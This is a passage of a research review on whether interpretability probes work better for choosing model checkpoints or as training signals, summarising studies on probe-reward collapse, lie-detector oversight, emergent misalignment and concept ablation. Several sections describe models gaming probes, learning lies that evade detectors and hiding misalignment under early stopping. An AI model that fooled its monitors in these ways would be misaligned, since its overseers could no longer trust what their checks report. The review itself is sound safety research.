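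The ordinary training arm shows how much of the improvement comes from the intervention. If it had reached 71 instead of 51, almost all of the improvement would have come from the extra training. If neither the oracle pick nor the intervention had got above 52, the developer would have learned little about the readout, because nothing in the experiment would have done well on the new data.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

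The arms should use equal compute. If the pool has ten separately trained models, training with the probe should also get ten runs' worth of compute, either as one longer run or as ten attempts. A pool of checkpoints from one run requires far fewer resources, since the developer only has to store and score them. Labelling examples and fitting the probe should count toward the total for every arm that uses the probe.

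The two methods should also get equal tuning. If a developer tries 20 equally good settings of an intervention, each measured with a standard error of 2 points, luck will make the best-scoring one look about 3.7 points better than it is, on average. A readout whose layer and selection rule were fixed in advance gets no such advantage.

Finally, neither side may use the held-out data beforehand, even to choose the strength of the intervention or when to stop training, except to make the oracle pick. *Don't stop me now* (2026), which compares rules for when to stop training, likewise uses the best test score along a run only as a reference point. Chang and colleagues kept the training run, the checkpoints and the test questions fixed while they varied the amount of validation data, so a better result could not come from extra training. They averaged over all checkpoints that tied for the best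 score, so an arbitrary tie-breaking rule, like the one that affected the ranking of attention heads, could not affect the result.

When the intervention trains on a probe, the final score also has to come from something other than that probe, because a model trained to get a good probe score will usually get one whether or not its behaviour has improved.

A search of papers from 2025 onwards found no study that used the same probe both to select checkpoints and to train a model, and so none with all five arms. But several studies have trained models on a probe's output, and two of them also used the same probe to select among a model's answers.

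### One probe as a selector and as a reward

The closest direct comparison of the two uses comes from a Stanford student project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), which selected answers rather than checkpoints. Yeung and Ramaswamy trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine three or four numbers into an equation that reaches a target. A program checks whether the equation is correct.

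The probe is a logistic regression on the layer 16 activations, taken after the model has finished its reasoning and just before it answers. It predicted with an AUROC of 0.98 whether the answer would be correct.

The probe worked well as a selector. The model attempted each of 406 held-out puzzles 16 times, and keeping the attempt with the highest probe score raised accuracy from 54.9% for a single attempt to 67.0%, a gain of 12.1 points. On a model three times larger, the gain was 8.6 points. The model also often wrote several answers within one attempt. Taking the last answer gave 57.4% accuracy, taking the probe's choice gave 66.1%, and a perfect choice would have given 67.1%, so the probe captured about 90% of the possible gain.

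The students then used the same probe as the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a high reward. They compared this with using the checking program as the reward. The table gives the accuracy of the first answer in each attempt.

| Starting model | Before | After 100 steps, program as reward | After 100 steps, probe as reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
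| Trained on example solutions | 29.0% | 55.0% | 7.3% |
| The same model after training with the program | 55.0% | not tested | 23.6% |

In both runs the average probe score rose to 0.99 while the model got worse at the puzzles. (The students also give the second drop as 25 points instead of 31, using the accuracy recorded during training.) Before this training, correct answers tended to use a structured style of reasoning, and the probe had apparently learned to recognise that style. Once rewarded by the probe, the model used the style every time, whether or not the equation was right, and the correlation between style and correctness fell from 0.32 to 0.03.

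The probe had the same weakness when it was used for selection, but the weakness did less harm. The 16 attempts came from a model that had never trained on the probe, so style and correctness still went together. Reinforcement learning changed the attempts themselves. This contrast fits the argument in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* that selecting with a detector does not spoil it the way training on it does.

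Best-of-16 requires the model to make 16 attempts at every new puzzle. The students reduced this to an average of 6.3 attempts by stopping as soon as one scored at least 0.95, which gave 67.5% accuracy.

### Selecting checkpoints after training on the probe

Each row of the logs from the two probe-reward runs gives the average probe score and the accuracy at one step, so we can check what would have happened if a developer had used the probe to select a checkpoint.

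| Step | Run 1, probe score | Run 1, accuracy | Run 2, probe score | Run 2, accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.452 | 57.2% | 0.471 | 29.8% |
| 20 | 0.561 | 58.2% | 0.863 | 19.0% |
| 30 | 0.553 | 52.5% | 0.925 | 20.7% |
| 40 | 0.687 | 52.8% | 0.957 | 21.5% |
| 60 | 0.947 | 38.5% | 0.990 | 20.3% |
| 99 | 0.991 | 32.1% | 0.990 | 16.6% |

In run 1, which started from the stronger model, the "keep the highest" rule would select step 99. Its accuracy is 32.1%, compared with an average of 48.6% across the six steps and 58.2% at the best step. In run 2, steps 60 and 99 tie for the highest probe score, and both are less accurate than the run's average of 21.3%. The selection in either run would be a hard failure if these accuracies held on new data, but they were logged during training.

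Selecting models by a probe's readout is risky when training has already optimised them on the same readout. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* describes such a test as worse than useless, because bad models pass it more often than good ones, so a developer would do better to keep the first model they trained.

The first row shows a different problem at step 0, when neither model had trained on the probe. One model was nearly twice as accurate as the other, yet its average probe score was slightly lower. Although the probe had an AUROC of 0.98 within the stronger model, its average scores were not comparable between models. Each average comes from a single training batch, so the exact order may be chance, but a 27-point difference in accuracy should have been visible in the scores.

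### Limiting the probe's influence on the reward

Yeung and Ramaswamy also tried two ways of using the probe in training without making it the whole reward. In one, the reward was the probe's output multiplied by the program's score. The program gives at most 0.1 for a wrong answer, so the reward for a wrong answer can't exceed 0.1, however high the probe's output is. In the other, the model made eight attempts at each puzzle, and only the four with the highest probe scores contributed to training. The program still supplied the reward.

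Neither method caused a collapse. First-answer accuracy was 61.1% with the product and 59.8% with the filter, compared with 58.3% for ordinary training with the program. Neither difference is significant when the students count one attempt per puzzle. The filter reduced the average number of answers per attempt from 1.83 to 0.91. These methods are safer because they keep an exact check on the answers. However, a developer with such a check would have less need for a probe, and most tasks where a probe would be valuable have no such check.

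The students also tested whether training on the probe had made its direction able to steer the model. Before training, adding the direction to the activations changed accuracy by −7 to +2 points relative to adding a random direction. After training, the largest effect was +8 points. They conclude that the direction had become partly causal, but the evidence is weak because the 8-point effect has a standard error of around 6 points with 97 test cases.

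### Feature rewards against hallucination

A larger experiment had a more encouraging result, though the company that developed the method ran it. That company is Goodfire, which builds tools for reading the internal states of AI models. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used probes to reduce hallucinations (false claims that a model states as fact) in the 12-billion-parameter model Gemma-3-12B-IT.

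1. One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and another estimates how likely each one is to be false.
2. When a claim looks false, the model has to decide whether to keep, retract or correct it, and writes a suitable response.
3. A further probe grades the retraction or correction.
4. In training, the reward is this grade multiplied by two ratings from the original model, for whether the response is legible and whether it has substance.

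The system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. At each flagged claim, it generated 32 possible responses and used the probes to choose the best one, so the reduction reflects both training and selection. Of the 58 points, 35 come from inserting corrections into the text while the model is still writing, which makes its later claims more careful, and 13 come from the corrections themselves. Only 10 come from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place.

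Much of the gain doesn't require training. The original model, with the same monitoring and with corrections inserted into its text, had about 31% fewer hallucinations. This result serves the same purpose as the ordinary arm in the five-arm comparison. Without it, the whole 58% reduction would look like an effect of the probe's reward.

The probes also worked as selectors on the model before reinforcement learning. With 256 candidate responses for each false claim, selecting by probe gave a success rate nearly 15 points higher than selecting by Gemma's own grades from 1 to 10. The probes still worked after reinforcement learning, with about the same success rates whether they read the original model's activations or the trained model's, although Prasad and colleagues tested this with only one random seed.

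During training, the researchers fed the trained model's text to a frozen copy of the original model, and the probes read that copy. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* explains that the model could then raise its reward only by writing different text, not by changing its activations. The Stanford students instead reloaded the copy from the latest checkpoint each round. But the Stanford model mainly exploited the probe through its text, which a frozen copy would not prevent. Goodfire's task was also narrower, its model was much larger and its reward had two other components, so we can't tell which difference prevented a collapse.

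Prasad and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the evaluation. The same language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, supplied the labels for the probes and judged the final answers. If it made systematic mistakes, the probes may have learned them, and the final score would count those mistakes as successes. The researchers checked a sample by hand. They also checked whether the trained model had simply become more cautious, and found that it made about as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6).

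The main practical advantage is lower cost. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost $3,818, and Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini instead would have cost $344,064.

### Probes that choose the training examples

A probe can also influence training by choosing the examples. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, making it more likely to write the preferred one. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, used a probe to build such pairs. A one-billion-parameter version of Gemma wrote five responses to each of 10,000 toxic comments. For each comment, the response the probe scored least toxic became the preferred one, and the one it scored most toxic became the rejected one.

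They also used a probe in supervised training on the toxic comments themselves. There the probe supplied an extra term in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \lambda\, p_{\text{probe}}(h)$$

The first term is the usual loss for predicting text, $p_{\text{probe}}(h)$ is the toxicity that the frozen probe predicts from the average activation $h$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that prediction. Training directly adjusts the model's activations to lower the second term.

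| Training | Toxic responses before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO, pairs chosen by one probe | 23% | 14% |
| DPO, pairs chosen by ten probes | 23% | 15% |
| DPO, pairs chosen by a text classifier | 23% | 11% |
| Supervised, no probe | 22% | 38% |
| Supervised, with one or ten probes | 22% | 35% |

Using the probe to select examples worked better than using it as a loss term, but the experiment is too small to establish that this difference is real. Each rate comes from 100 prompts and one training run, so a three-point difference between two methods could easily be due to chance, and even the fall from 23% to 14% is not conclusive.

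The comparison also favours the text classifier, because Wehner and Fritz used the same classifier to choose its training pairs and to measure toxicity at the end. They didn't expect probes to outperform the classifier on toxicity, which is easy to recognise from the text. They chose toxicity as a simple test case before moving on to deception, where reading the activations might have an advantage.

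A newly trained probe could still detect toxicity after either DPO or supervised training. After DPO, its AUROC was 0.926 when one probe had chosen the training pairs and 0.992 when ten had, but only 0.770 when the text classifier had. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training on pairs chosen by a probe favors keeping toxic and non-toxic responses distinct in the model's activations. After supervised training, the new probes had AUROCs between 0.957 and 0.973.

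### Lie detectors that send responses for review

The safety organisation FAR AI tested a method in which a probe's output determines who judges each training example. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to detect lies and applied it to pairs of truthful and deceptive responses. An expensive, reliable reviewer judged the responses that the probe flagged, and a cheap reviewer who could be fooled by plausible lies judged the rest.

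The experiment simulates both reviewers with fixed rewards. A truthful response gets 1, a lie that the detector misses gets 2, and a flagged lie gets −1. The chance that the lie becomes the preferred response is

$$P(\text{lie preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_{\text{lie}}}}{e^{R_{\text{lie}}} + e^{R_{\text{truth}}}},$$

which is about 73% for an undetected lie and 12% for a flagged one. The researchers then train a reward model on these preferences and use it for reinforcement learning. A penalty keeps the model's output probabilities close to their starting values.

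When models were trained with a detector that caught 99% of the lies in the training data, undetected lies made up 34% of the one-billion-parameter model's responses and 14% of the 405-billion-parameter model's, the largest tested. Hollinsworth and colleagues emphasise this favourable trend with size. But if the detector still caught 99% of lies after training, undetected lies would make up at most 1% of responses, even if every response were a lie. Either the trained models tell lies that the detector is much more likely to miss, or GPT-4o, which judged the responses, mistook many honest ones for lies. The first explanation is plausible because an undetected lie earns a higher reward than the truth.

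A cheaper version of the method rejects flagged responses without sending them to a reviewer, and worked about as well when the detector caught nearly all lies. It depends on the detector rarely flagging honest responses, which was true only when the detector's training data matched the data for the new task. Hollinsworth and colleagues set each detector to catch 90% of lies and compared how many honest responses it flagged:

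| Detector's training data | Llama, 70 billion parameters | Qwen, 32 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same dataset as the task | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| Other datasets | 3.7% to 14% | 43% to 67% |

With the mismatched Qwen detectors, reviewers would have to check around half of all honest responses, and most of the savings would disappear. A similar problem occurred when the detector was trained on other models' text but the model was trained on its own. For the eight-billion-parameter Llama, the detector flagged more than half of truthful responses at high detection rates. The method therefore needs examples of lies from the task at hand, which a developer may not have.

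### Frozen and continually updated probes

Models can learn to satisfy a frozen probe without changing their behaviour. One possible remedy is to keep updating the probe as the model changes. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), by researchers in Zurich and Tübingen, tests this with probes as the only signal for better behaviour. The model writes responses, a probe scores each token's activation $h$ with a number $z(h)$ that is positive for unwanted behaviour, and the loss is

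$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \max\big(0,\; 1 + z(h_t)\big) + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} .$$

$T$ is the set of response tokens. The first term reaches zero once every token scores −1 or lower. The second, weighted by $\beta$, penalises changes in how the model responds to ordinary prompts. In the updated version, the researchers trained the probe for a few more steps after each change to the model, on the current model's activations for the same labelled responses.

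With frozen probes, the first term fell to zero while harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Updated probes substantially reduced harmfulness in both models tested. One model had lost its refusals through an earlier modification, and the other had never been trained to refuse. Neither became much worse on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions.

The checkpoints that the researchers selected had low harmfulness, but at most 1% of their responses to harmful requests were explicit refusals. When asked for instructions to build a bomb, for instance, a model gave a recipe for a dish that it called a "bomb". Many other responses were garbled, especially from the model that had never learned to refuse, and a developer who measured only harmfulness would count these as successes.

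The honesty results were better in that the responses stayed coherent. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B and tested whether it contradicted its own stated beliefs when a prompt pressured it to lie. Its honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one updated linear probe and to 0.75 with several used together. They selected the checkpoint with the highest honesty score, apparently on the same 100 prompts that they report, so luck may have added a few hundredths to the score, but it can't explain a rise of 0.28.

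The study also compared updated probes with DPO on the same pairs of harmful and harmless responses. The probes balanced safety and general ability better with small amounts of data, and the two methods were about equal with 5,000 pairs. This is close to comparing ordinary training with an intervention.

A probe's initial ability to detect harmfulness did not predict its usefulness for training. A single linear probe and a group of 16 non-linear probes separated harmful from harmless activations about equally well, but training on the group led to less harmful models. As with steering, a developer can't choose a probe for training by AUROC alone.

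### Training a model to lie detectably

In an informal experiment described in *Inverting the Most Forbidden Technique*, the experimenter instead trained Llama 3.1 8B to make its deception easier for a probe to detect, using the probe's classification error as the loss. The probe and the model were both trained on examples of deception in role-playing scenarios.

Detection improved on held-out role-playing examples. But on other kinds of deception, such as answering factual questions after being told to be dishonest, detection became worse than before the training. Limiting the number of weights that the training could change reversed only part of this decline. The experimenter gives five-to-one odds that this happened because the model had amplified something specific to the role-playing data and not really connected to deception.

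This is weak evidence because it comes from only one model, but a developer who checked only held-out examples from the same dataset would have concluded that the probe had become more reliable.

### The dispute over training on model internals

Training on a probe's output is controversial in AI safety. Wehner and Fritz note that critics call training against interpretability tools "The Most Forbidden Technique".

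The critics' main argument is that developers need these tools as a final test. Training can hide bad behaviour in a model's outputs, but a developer can still check the model's written reasoning and then its activations. A developer who has trained on the activations has nothing further to check. If the probe stops detecting deception, the deception may have stopped, or it may have moved to where the probe can't detect it. Critics also expect companies to adopt any method that appears to work without waiting for evidence on this point, and to assume that it has done no damage until someone proves otherwise. Some object less to the research than to companies selling such methods to the leading AI developers.

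Defenders of training on probes reply that all training optimises an imperfect stand-in for what the developer wants, and that nobody has shown that activations are a worse stand-in than outputs. The reward models developers already use to train on human preferences are not very different from a probe on the last layer. Reading activations might also allow developers to reward good reasons as well as good behaviour, for example by checking whether a model acted honestly only because it recognised a test. Interpretability also includes many methods, so if a linear probe stops working after training, a non-linear probe or a probe for a related concept may still work. Some defenders add that today's lie detectors are too unreliable to serve as a final test, so developers would lose less by training on them than critics suppose.

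The defenders also argue that training tends to find the easiest way to reduce the loss, so a probe only has to be harder to fool than the desired behaviour is to learn. This would explain both the Stanford and the Goodfire results. Imitating the style of correct reasoning was easier for a very small model than solving more puzzles, while for a larger model, retracting a doubtful claim may be easier than finding text that misleads the probe.

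People who support this research disagree about whether to update the probe. Some worry that repeated updates teach the model to make a property unreadable by any probe, whereas after training on a frozen probe, a new probe could probably still read it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* provides some evidence against this worry. New linear probes fitted after training had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, close to their values on the original models. These figures come from examples like those used to train the probes, and the researchers leave open what would happen under stronger optimisation.

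The disagreement depends largely on whether different detectors fail together. Wehner and Fritz ran a mild test of this by holding two toxicity probes out of training. After DPO with one probe, the two held-out probes still had an AUROC of 0.938, but they were of the same type and trained on the same kind of data. Participants in the debate have proposed a harder test, which is to collect several unrelated methods of detecting misalignment, train a model against one, and measure how much worse the others become at detecting the remaining misbehaviour.

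## Checkpoint selection compared with interventions during training

A developer can also change what a model learns without rewarding it for a probe's score, for example by lowering the learning rate, mixing in other data or removing a direction from the activations during training. As in the five-arm comparison, how much these interventions help depends on how good the best checkpoint of an ordinary run already is.

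Much of the evidence concerns emergent misalignment, broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes the original 2025 case, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and it then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in unrelated conversations. In these experiments the narrow task is itself harmful, so researchers can measure separately how well a model has learned the task and how far the harm has spread.

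### Stopping early or lowering the learning rate

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters on insecure code. Each open model made one pass through 5,400 examples, in about 40 steps, and a control copy trained on secure code. The models then completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as "When my existence is threatened, I would", and a language model scored the completions from 0 to 10. The researchers counted a model as emergently misaligned if it scored significantly lower than its control.

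Two of the 12 open models met this definition with both random seeds, and three more did with one seed. For these seven runs, Schreiber and Goldstein searched backwards from the last checkpoint and kept the latest one that did not differ significantly from the control. Task progress is the share of the full run's learning of insecure code that had occurred by this checkpoint.

| Model | Task progress | Selected step, out of 40 | Seed |
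| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100% | 8 | 200 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 93.3% | 8 | 100 |
| Qwen3-235B | 75.1% | 12 | 200 |
| Qwen3-235B | 96.6% | 24 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 87.2% | 28 | 200 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 100% | 32 | 200 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 98.5% | 36 | 200 |

The average is 93%. The rule selects checkpoints by their behaviour and then by task progress, without a probe. This is close to an oracle pick because the researchers chose and scored each checkpoint on the same benchmark. The table's results are therefore a rough upper limit on what a readout could have achieved in these runs. A good readout would have been useful on DeepSeek-V3.1, since about four fifths of the run comes after step 8 and a randomly chosen checkpoint would usually be misaligned.

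"Not significantly different" is a lenient standard, however. At the end of training, Llama-3.1-70B with seed 100 passed with a gap of 0.99 points to its control (p = 0.051), while Qwen3-30B-Base with seed 200 failed with a gap of 1.00. Searching backwards for a pass also makes it more likely that a misaligned checkpoint will pass by luck. If five late checkpoints were all misaligned and the test caught each one 80% of the time (invented numbers), at least one would pass 67% of the time. Neighbouring checkpoints can also differ abruptly, as Wen and colleagues found in pretraining, so a pass at one step is weak evidence about the next.

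OpenAI's fine-tuning service returns only the final model, so Schreiber and Goldstein couldn't stop GPT-4o early. They lowered its learning rate to 0.03 times the default instead. The gap to the control fell from 2.38 points to 0.56, a reduction of 76.5%, and the model kept 97.7% of its task performance. (Elsewhere they give GPT-4o a gap of 13.4 percentage points on this benchmark, or 1.34 points out of ten. From that starting point, the reduction would be 58%.)

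Checkpoint selection and a lower learning rate were never tried on the same model, so these figures don't show which is better. The two may have much the same effect, because a run with a very low learning rate moves the weights less and could end up near an early checkpoint of the ordinary run. A lower rate has an advantage over checkpoint selection only if it leads to a model that the ordinary run never passes through.

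In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, including some that repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. They then searched for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and better alignment than the other. The largest advantage they found shrank as they evaluated more answers, which one would expect if it were mostly noise.

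In most of their experiments, misalignment rose as the training loss fell. If all runs lie on one such curve, selecting a checkpoint with a readout only picks a point on it, and better alignment comes with a higher loss on the task. Schreiber and Goldstein's results look better partly because they measured task skill, which can level off while the loss keeps falling. Zhang and colleagues found that activations recorded before fine-tuning explained 20% to 50% of the variation in later alignment scores. But this variation was between evaluation questions, so the result doesn't show that activations can rank checkpoints.

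### Where early stopping failed

Early stopping worked much less well when the training data were reckless medical advice. All 12 open models became misaligned, and on average, the latest passing checkpoint had completed only 38.6% of the fall in training loss. None of the passing checkpoints had reached 90%, and one model had no passing checkpoint. Loss and task progress are different measures, so the figures for medicine and code aren't directly comparable. Still, if no checkpoint combined the skill with good alignment, even the oracle pick was poor and a better readout would not have helped.

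Schreiber and Goldstein also tested truthfulness. Training on insecure code reduced it significantly in 13 runs. In 11 of these, stopping early avoided the loss and kept 99% of task performance on average. In the other two, the latest passing checkpoint had learned 5.9% of the task in one run and none of it in the other. The researchers suggest that these two models learned something general, such as being deceptive, from the start. They propose a lower learning rate for such cases but didn't test it.

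One of the two failures was DeepSeek-V3.1-Base with seed 200. Its selected checkpoint in the table, step 36, scores very well on the alignment benchmark, but the model failed the truthfulness test at every checkpoint after step 3. A developer who selected on alignment alone would have kept a less truthful model.

A selected checkpoint can also misbehave on prompts outside the test. When a system prompt told the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 to be evil, 45% of its completions were misaligned, compared with 36% for the control and 74% for the fully trained model. Under three such prompts, early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave 43% to 48% misaligned completions, close to the 52% to 53% for full training and well above the 21% to 27% for the control. Early stopping had apparently hidden much of Qwen's misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* reports that, after other remedies, models similarly behaved well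 on standard questions but misbehaved when the questions contained cues from the training data.

A readout might reveal this if the activations or weights differed even on ordinary prompts. Fierro and Roger developed one candidate, which measures how closely the change in a model's weights points in a known misalignment direction. Schreiber and Goldstein consider it promising for choosing checkpoints, but the evidence so far comes only from models with 7 billion parameters.

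### Removing a concept during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning prevents a model from using chosen concepts while it learns a task. kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, describe these steps:

1. Find candidate directions in the activations. One method fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way, subtracts the original model's activations from the new ones, and finds the main directions of the difference. Another uses the features of a sparse autoencoder.
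2. Read the text examples that score highest or lowest on each direction, and mark the directions that represent unwanted concepts, such as violence or illegal activity.
3. Fine-tune the original model again, removing the marked directions from its activations at every step.
4. Use the finished model normally, with nothing removed.

The third step uses the projection from the earlier test of whether a model relies on a direction, but applies it to all the marked directions and throughout training. The projection also removes these directions from the gradient flowing back through this point. Later layers therefore can't read the marked directions there, and earlier layers get no training signal to write to them.

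The method reduced misalignment about tenfold overall while the models still learned to write insecure code. With directions from the activation differences, it reduced misalignment 18-fold on a Qwen model and sixfold on a Mistral model. Removing directions that the researchers had interpreted worked better than removing random ones.

They also compared the method with training for fewer steps, which is close to choosing an earlier checkpoint. At the same level of code vulnerability, the models trained with ablation were much less misaligned. This is better evidence for an intervention than a comparison with the final model alone, because it suggests that no checkpoint from the ordinary run would have matched the result.

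The version with activation differences uses more resources than choosing a checkpoint because it needs an ordinary fine-tuning run first and people to interpret the directions. kh4dien and colleagues expect adding examples of good behaviour to work better against emergent misalignment where such examples exist. They also warn that a model may still learn the unwanted behaviour despite the removal of those directions, or learn a different unwanted behaviour.

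Developers who intervene during training may still need to choose a checkpoint. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a method that penalises selected internal features during fine-tuning. The method limited misalignment for one pass through the data, but misalignment returned when training continued.

### When every candidate has learned the same cue

Selection is weakest when a misleading cue is present throughout the training data. In one of kh4dien and colleagues' tests, models had to choose the grammatically correct pronoun, but in every training example that pronoun also matched a gender stereotype about a profession. In another, each prompt contained two multiple-choice questions on different topics, and the model had to learn which one to ignore. The evaluation data reversed the cue. Models trained in the ordinary way generalised wrongly in most settings, and ablation raised accuracy from near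 0% to near 100% in some of them.

Suppose that candidate $k$ follows the cue on a share $q_k$ of questions and the intended rule on the rest. When the cue always agrees with the rule, accuracy is 100% whatever $q_k$ is. When the cue is reversed, accuracy is

$$a_k = 1 - q_k .$$

If every candidate has a $q_k$ between 0.97 and 1, the best one gets 3% on the reversed test. A perfect readout of $q_k$ would find that model, but the model would be nearly as useless as the others. Selection could help with the bracket models of Li and colleagues because each rule had been learned by some of them.

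A larger pool would help only if training sometimes produced a model that hadn't learned the cue. If one run in 100 did, a pool of 48 would contain at least one such model 38% of the time, and the readout would still have to identify it. Going back to early checkpoints wouldn't solve the problem either, because a checkpoint that guesses between two answers hasn't learned the task, even though its 50% on the reversed test is better than 3%.

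Ablation works only if the developer suspects the cue and can find a direction for it. It failed on a task with two closely related grammatical questions because the researchers couldn't separate the features.

### The costs of five defences

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared five ways to prevent emergent misalignment during fine-tuning:

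- A KL penalty keeps the model's output probabilities close to the original model's.
- A feature penalty, called LDIFS, keeps its activations close to the original ones.
- Preventive steering adds an "evil" direction to the activations during training, so that the weights don't have to produce it.
- Inoculation prompting trains the model under a system prompt that tells it to be evil, which gives it a reason for the bad answers that doesn't apply elsewhere.
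- Interleaving mixes in ordinary instruction data, here 5% on top of the harmful data.

The researchers also developed a version of interleaving that selects the added examples. Let $\bar{L}_{\text{mis}}(d)$ be the average loss of several deliberately misaligned models on example $d$, and $L_{\text{al}}(d)$ the loss of an aligned model. The method prefers examples with a high

$$s_d = \frac{\bar{L}_{\text{mis}}(d) - L_{\text{al}}(d)}{L_{\text{al}}(d) + \varepsilon},$$

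where the small constant $\varepsilon$ limits the influence of examples with an unusually low loss. It also drops refusals, which had made the models' answers less coherent.

The first three numeric columns are averages over four harmful datasets (code, legal, medical and security) for Qwen2.5-7B. The last column comes from a separate experiment in which a smaller Qwen model was trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning, starting from 66.3% accuracy.

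| Defence | Misaligned general answers | Incoherent general answers | Harmful answers on the narrow task | Mathematics accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% | 90.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% | 87.7% |
| Feature penalty | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% | not reported |
| Preventive steering | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% | 38.3% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% | 91.0% |
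| Interleaving, random examples | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% | 91.3% |
| Interleaving, selected examples | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% | not reported |

A high figure for the narrow task is good here because it means the defence didn't stop the model from learning what the data taught. The KL penalty halved this learning. It also prevented the model from learning arithmetic with redefined operators: the model scored 0% to 1% with the penalty, compared with 30% to 38% after ordinary training. Preventive steering worked well against misalignment but ruined reinforcement learning. Interleaving with selected examples had the best balance, though it led to far more incoherent answers than the KL penalty or steering did.

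The language results come from single runs, and the researchers chose each defence's settings on the 7-billion-parameter model. They then reused those settings on a 32-billion-parameter model, which is a fairer test. There, 30.3% of general answers were misaligned without a defence, 0.6% with steering, 2.8% with the KL penalty, and 4.5% with either inoculation prompting or selected interleaving. All four defences still reduced misalignment, but selected interleaving no longer did better than inoculation prompting.

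The study did not test selecting a checkpoint from the undefended runs, but its medical results suggest that it would have been hard to match the best defence this way. On the smaller model, selected interleaving lowered misaligned general answers from 19.8% to 1.5% and left harmful medical answers at about 52%. Schreiber and Goldstein found no checkpoint in their medical runs that separated the two behaviours like this. However, the two studies used different models, data and tests, and Schreiber and Goldstein's stricter comparison with a control might have flagged even the remaining 1.5%.

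A defence may not have removed the problem even if the model passes the general questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites evidence that prompts can still bring out the behaviour in inoculated models. In other settings, inoculation made two of six models more likely to comply with explicit requests for the behaviour it was meant to prevent.

### Persona vectors as a monitor and as an intervention

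The "evil" direction in preventive steering is a persona vector, a method that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. As Kaczér and colleagues describe it, one asks a model $N$ questions under a system prompt that calls for evil answers and again under one that calls for helpful answers. At a given layer, the vector is the average difference in activations:

$$e = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\big)$$

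Here $h_i^{+}$ is the average activation over the evil answer to question $i$, and $h_i^{-}$ is the average over the helpful answer. Preventive steering replaces each activation $h$ with $h + \alpha e$ during training, where $\alpha$ sets the steering strength.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, also lists monitoring among the uses of persona vectors. For this, one measures how far a model's average activation $\bar{h}$ lies along the vector:

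$$m = \frac{\bar{h}\cdot e}{\lVert e \rVert}$$

A developer could calculate $m$ for every checkpoint of an ordinary run, select the checkpoint with the lowest $m$ among those that had learned the task, and compare it with a model trained by preventive steering. This would test the same direction for both checkpoint selection and steering during training. Kaczér and colleagues tested only the steering.

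In such a comparison, $m$ couldn't serve as the final score. Suppose the training data push the activation at this layer towards some value $h^{*}$. With $\alpha e$ already added, the weights only have to supply $h^{*} - \alpha e$. Once the developer removes the steering, $m$ is lower by $\alpha\lVert e \rVert$ than it would have been after ordinary training. The steered model would therefore score better on the monitor even if its behaviour were no better.

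A commenter on kh4dien and colleagues' post points out that the post's method removes an unwanted direction during training while Chen and colleagues' method adds one, and that both reduce misalignment. Plausibly, both make the direction less useful for the weights to learn, because ablation stops later layers from using it and steering already supplies it.

### Image models that improve on one task and get worse on another

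Vision research has a clearer case of a good score leading to the wrong checkpoint. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on unlabelled images. The model cuts each image into patches and computes one vector for each patch and one for the whole image. To follow its progress, the researchers fitted a linear classifier to the whole-image vectors and measured its accuracy on ImageNet, so this score is a readout from a refitted probe. They also fitted a linear layer to the patch vectors for segmentation, the task of labelling every part of an image.

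ImageNet accuracy rose throughout training, but segmentation performance declined after about 200,000 steps and eventually fell below its early level. Keeping the checkpoint with the highest ImageNet accuracy would have meant keeping the last one. For segmentation, this was probably a hard failure, because better checkpoints existed and the last one was likely below the run's average.

Selecting on segmentation instead would have meant choosing an early checkpoint with lower recognition accuracy. A 200,000-step run that the researchers used to compare datasets reached 87.2% on ImageNet, while the long run reached 88.2% before any repair. If the two runs are comparable, the early checkpoint would have been about one percentage point less accurate.

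The researchers' repair, Gram anchoring, kept most of both. It compares the model with an earlier checkpoint, called the Gram teacher:

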